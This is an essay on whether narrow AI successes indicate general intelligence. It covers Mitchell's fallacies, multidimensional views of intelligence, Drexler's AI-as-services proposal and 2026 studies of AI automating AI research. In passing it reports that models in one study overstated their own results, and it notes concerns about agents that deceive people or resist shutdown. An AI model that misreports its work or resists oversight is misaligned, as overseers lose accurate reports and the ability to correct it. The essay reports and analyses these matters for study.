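In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an early collection of AI papers, placed computer programs at the low end of a continuum of intelligence, with people further along. They noted that nobody had proved there was an obstacle in between, and they defined progress in the field as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree had made progress toward a flight to the moon. He added that an alchemist could also have said that nobody had proved there was an obstacle to turning lead into gold.

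Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, describes the first-step fallacy, a term Dreyfus took from Bar-Hillel for the assumption that progress on a narrow task is a step toward general AI. Her examples are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering program Watson, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, all of which people had described as such steps.

Deep Blue's knowledge was all about chess and could not help a machine do anything else. GPT-3 was an early version of the general-purpose models that now translate, write programs and explain photographs. OpenAI developed its successors largely by training on more data with more computing power, so the people who called GPT-3 a step toward general intelligence seem to have been right. AlexNet was somewhere in between, because the program could only sort photographs but engineers could reuse its method for many other tasks.

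A high score on the task a system was built for is weak evidence of progress toward general intelligence. Success on tasks its developers never prepared it for is much stronger evidence.

Mitchell describes three other fallacies. One is to assume that whatever is easy for people will be easy for machines. In 2016 Andrew Ng suggested that AI could soon automate almost any mental task that takes a person less than a second. His rule covers naming an object, but it also covers seeing which of two things is further away, and GPT-4o got that wrong almost 30% of the time in 2024. Another fallacy is to think that intelligence happens only in the brain. Mitchell argues that human thought also depends on the body and the emotions, which may well be true, but models without bodies have learned to explain photographs.

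The remaining fallacy is to treat a program's name as evidence of what it can do. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that programmers would call a routine "UNDERSTAND" and then believe that it understood. He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still persuade anyone. Mitchell applies this to benchmarks, such as a reading test on which high scores led to headlines about computers reading better than people. The claim that machines surpassed people at "image recognition" in 2015 has the same defect. Described literally, a program allowed five guesses per image from a list of 1,000 labels made fewer errors than one well-practised student. That was still impressive, but the description does not suggest that the program could see.

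It is also a mistake to assume that sceptics must be wrong about a new task because they were wrong about neural networks before. Their past errors are evidence mainly about tasks like the ones they misjudged. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, argues that the famous victories came in areas with clear right answers, such as chess and object recognition. Predicting who will commit a crime is different because the future depends on things that no collection of past examples records. The essay also dismissed as hype the idea that general intelligence was near, and general models have since done far more than its tone would have led readers to expect, but better language models have not made crimes predictable.

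### Why intelligence may not have a single scale

Dreyfus objected to a continuum because he thought it had a gap. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that there is no single continuum. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. There are many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to weight them.

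Suppose we score a person and a model out of 100 on three abilities. The numbers are invented.

| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Naming objects | 80 | 78 |
| Judging depth | 95 | 70 |
| Proving theorems | 10 | 90 |
| Average, all counting equally | 61.7 | 79.3 |
| Average, with theorems counting for 10% and the others 45% each | 79.8 | 75.6 |

The model is more intelligent by one average and the person by the other. Someone who cares about mathematics will prefer the first average, and someone who needs a driver will prefer the second.

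Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", with superhuman abilities alongside mistakes that hardly any person would make. For example, changes to a picture that people can't see have led an image classifier to label a cat as guacamole. They argue that such mistakes don't prove that the classifier has understood nothing, as critics often claim. They cite experiments in which classifiers responded consistently to real patterns in the pixels that people can't detect, and note that we don't treat our own optical illusions as proof that we lack intelligence. On their view, neither a strange failure nor a brilliant success on one task can show whether a system has general intelligence.

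They also reject a sharp line between narrow and general systems, because every system is limited in some ways and flexible in others. The distinction is still useful. If one system can do everything another can and more, it is more general however we weight the abilities, so we can safely say that GPT-5.4 is more general than a cheque reader. When each system is better at something, the answer can depend on how we weight the abilities.

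A single scale can also be useful for comparing systems of the same kind. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into one index of general capability, which tracks how well recent language models design experiments. These models have similar designs and training, so their abilities tend to rise together, much as people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. We can't assume that abilities will rise together in a very different kind of machine.

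If generality is a matter of degree, the claim that a task "needs general intelligence" is incomplete unless it includes how broad a system has to be to do the task, and in which areas. Software that reads breast scans for radiologists has to handle images of breasts but not poetry, and software that reads roads doesn't have to handle history.

### Drexler's proposal for AI as services

If tasks need different amounts of breadth, a society might get most of what it wants from AI without building one system that does everything. The engineer Eric Drexler described this possibility in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and proposed thinking of AI as a collection of services. Each service does a bounded task for a client, such as translating a document, with limited time and computing power, and then stops.

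New tasks will always come up that no existing service can do. Drexler's answer was that services can also do the work of developing new services. One might collect examples, another propose designs and another test the results. In image classification, people have done this work. AlexNet couldn't read a mammogram, but engineers using similar networks could build a program that did. If software took over the engineers' roles, the whole collection of services could learn to do almost anything, even if no single service could.

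This matters for AI safety because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns a single agent with long-term goals, which might deceive people or resist being shut down. A translation service doesn't need any goal that lasts after it finishes a document. People can also have one service check another's work, or compare answers from several services built by different teams. Drexler thought services would still carry risks, since people could misuse them or use them to build dangerous agents. But if he is right, we could have most of the benefits of superhuman AI without trusting one powerful agent.

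Critics have replied that general systems will outcompete dedicated ones anyway, partly because of cost. A developer can train one general model and sell it for thousands of purposes, while each dedicated system needs its own data and engineers. General models have already overtaken dedicated engines in translation, though a small classifier is still far cheaper for labelling millions of photographs.

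The breadth of a task also matters. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, responding to Drexler in 2019, argued that many complex tasks don't divide neatly into parts. His example was writing the response itself, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and draw on a wide range of background knowledge.

The last reason is autonomy. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that a system that acts for itself will outperform one that only advises people. The autonomous system doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step, and it can learn faster by choosing which actions to try and which data to examine. Companies that keep people in the loop would then lose business to companies that don't.

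Developments since 2019 fit neither side's view perfectly. The critics were right that breadth would be worth having in one system. But a general model that answers a question about one photograph and then stops is acting as a service, so a system can be broad without pursuing goals of its own. Drexler's safety argument depends more on keeping tasks bounded than on keeping systems narrow, and companies now let agents work on a single project for days.

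### Questions to ask

These arguments and the earlier cases suggest some questions to ask about any claim that a machine can do a task, or that only a general intelligence could.

- What inputs will the system get? ImageNet programs lost 11 to 14 points on new photographs from the same source, so a result on one set of inputs may not hold for another.
- Which answers may it give? GPT-4o named the objects in 99.6% of photographs when it chose from four random labels, and in 74.7% when it chose from 1,000.
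- What does an error cost? An average accuracy counts a dog in a cat search and a missed tumour alike.
- What happens when the system is unsure, and how much work does that leave for people? Šekrst describes a proposal to measure the human's share of a task separately from the machine's. For reading text, the human's share should ideally stay the same however long the text is. With a cheque reader that rejects 17% of cheques, the clerks' work grows with every batch.
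- Can someone check an answer for much less than it costs to produce? It may not even be clear what a right answer is. AI as Normal Technology mentions a team of data scientists working on car loans who struggled to define what their program should predict.
- Are there enough examples, or can the machine make its own by practising? Software can mark millions of attempted proofs, but only a few specialists can label a mammogram.
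- Has anyone quietly changed the task? Enthusiasts may loosen it, as when "translation" came to include getting the gist of a web page. Sceptics may tighten it once a machine succeeds. John McCarthy, who named the field of AI, reputedly complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore".

A task is a good candidate for a narrow system if we can limit its inputs and answers, errors do little harm or someone can catch them, and examples are plentiful. We should doubt claims that such a task needs general intelligence. If we can't limit the task, a broad system is usually more likely to succeed.

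The questions can also help predict the order in which AI will master tasks. Using them in 2016 would have suggested that mathematics would come early, because its answers are easy to check, although the experts surveyed that year expected it to come last. This is a weak test because the questions come from the same history they explain. A claim still in dispute would be a better test.

### Can AI automate AI research?

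If AI can automate AI research, each generation of models could help build the next, and progress might become much faster. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that AI has already automated a major part of the work, because most of the people he meets at leading AI companies now code entirely through AI systems. Programming suits machines by most of the tests above, since there is a vast amount of code to learn from and a program can be run to see if it works. But research also involves deciding which experiments to run, what the results mean and which problems are worth solving.

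*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures skill at designing experiments. It uses eight AI research tasks, kept secret so that models couldn't have seen the answers. In a similar task that was written but not used, the goal is to select the best 500 million tokens of training text from a messy pool ten times as large, in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts new text as accurately as possible. The tested model proposes the experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carries them out on one high-end graphics processor for up to 40 hours.

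The researchers also recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each task. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with an error range of 1.15 to 4.37. This figure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

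Two other studies from 2026 had much less encouraging results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which models had to invent a new training method. Their attempts were compared with a method from a recent paper that the models hadn't seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models' own reports overstated their results.

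Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 for running the models, and computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but the reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

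| | Jaffe and Sherburn | Owen and Bye | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI started with | A fixed problem, data and a practice score | A request for a better training method | A research question |
| What counted as success | A higher score with less computing | As large a gain as the human method's | A paper good enough to publish |
| Best result | 2.3 times the experts' efficiency | 15% of the human gain | Both papers rejected |

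The three studies don't contradict one another, because they tested different tasks under the name of "AI research". The last question above, about quietly changing the task, should therefore come first. Jaffe and Sherburn list the choice of problems among the things they didn't measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to measuring that skill by asking models which of two research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs of proposals, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

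Much of the gap comes from how easily results can be checked. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to make a model less deceptive or harder to misuse, with public benchmarks to measure success. The best agents' methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Jaffe and Sherburn instead hid the scoring method on four of their tasks. The two models they tested became about half as efficient, although with so few tasks the drop could have been chance. The experts didn't attempt this harder version, so we don't know how much it would have slowed them.

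When results are easy to check, a lab can also use a model's low cost to get better ones. For the price of one expert, it could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and keep the result that scores best. But if the results are papers on an open question, someone has to read all 32, and Kirgis and colleagues report that a proper review takes an expert days.

But checkability can't be the whole explanation. A better training method is easy to check, since the trained model scores higher, yet the models in Epoch AI's test still fell far short. They may have lacked new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality. Most followed a known recipe or combined known parts, and none contained an invention. But the human experts' submissions contained no inventions either. Forty hours on one processor may not be enough for anyone to invent much, so this result doesn't show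 that people have an ability the models lack.

The agents also handled doubt badly. Kirgis and colleagues told them to have other AI systems review their drafts, and in dozens of rounds those reviews never recommended acceptance. A bank's machine rejects a cheque it can't read reliably, but the agents added caveats to their findings and carried on. They had given up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours, and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. A lab could use the automated reviews to filter out bad papers, but in this study that would have removed every paper.

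These failures are limited evidence, partly because two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that a machine had written what they were reading, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. The standard was also high, since leading conferences reject most human submissions. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and a repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had nearly all the same problems, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

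Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote the essay on overconfident technologists, also worked on this study. Kirgis and colleagues point out that most of the evidence that AI can do AI research comes from verifiable tasks, in which an agent tries to improve a fixed score. These tasks leave out much of what researchers do, including open-ended work like deciding what evidence would settle a question or recognising when to start over. Forecasts of explosive progress depend on AI doing this open-ended work too, and they think the evidence that it can is thin.

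The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes the possibility of such progress much more seriously. It argues that once AI does all the coding, improvements in its research judgment could by themselves keep speeding up progress. Jaffe and Sherburn ran the group's model with the settings that one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, chose in August 2026, and got a 46% chance that superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, would arrive before 2030. Open-ended tests may also miss part of what AI already contributes, because a tool can make researchers much faster without being able to do a project alone. But METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, warns that AI's contribution is hard to separate from people's and that reports tend to favour successes.

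Much of the disagreement is about which trend to extend. If the efficiency figure in TasteVal kept doubling every three months, in a year a model would be about 37 times as efficient as the best experts. But the quality of the models' final results relative to the experts', regardless of the computing used, has doubled only about every 15 months, and at that rate would rise by about 77% in the same year. The first trend suggests that machines will soon do familiar kinds of research with very little computing, and the second that they will get better results than people, but more gradually.

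When Jaffe and Sherburn put their faster trend into the AI Futures Project's model and left Kokotajlo's other settings alone, the chance of superintelligence before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%, and the typical date moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that the skills they didn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve as fast as the ones they did. Results from Baig and colleagues and from Kirgis and colleagues cast doubt on that assumption, though neither study measured how quickly those skills are improving.

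None of this shows that AI research needs general intelligence, because all the systems in these studies are general models and there are no narrow ones to compare them with. TasteVal is a small test of Drexler's idea of dividing work into bounded roles, since one agent designed the experiments, another wrote the code and others monitored them. Jaffe and Sherburn also had Claude Opus 4.8 do everything itself. Working alone, it was 0.80 times as efficient as the best experts and cost $101 per run, compared with 0.84 times and $190 for the divided version. Dividing the work nearly doubled the price for about the same efficiency, as Drexler's critics would have expected.

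How much work is left for people may matter most to the forecasts. Jaffe and Sherburn also put their result into other researchers' economic model of AI progress. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, progress sustains itself across most of the range of assumptions that those researchers consider plausible. If a third of the money still pays for human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take up more than about 30% of spending.
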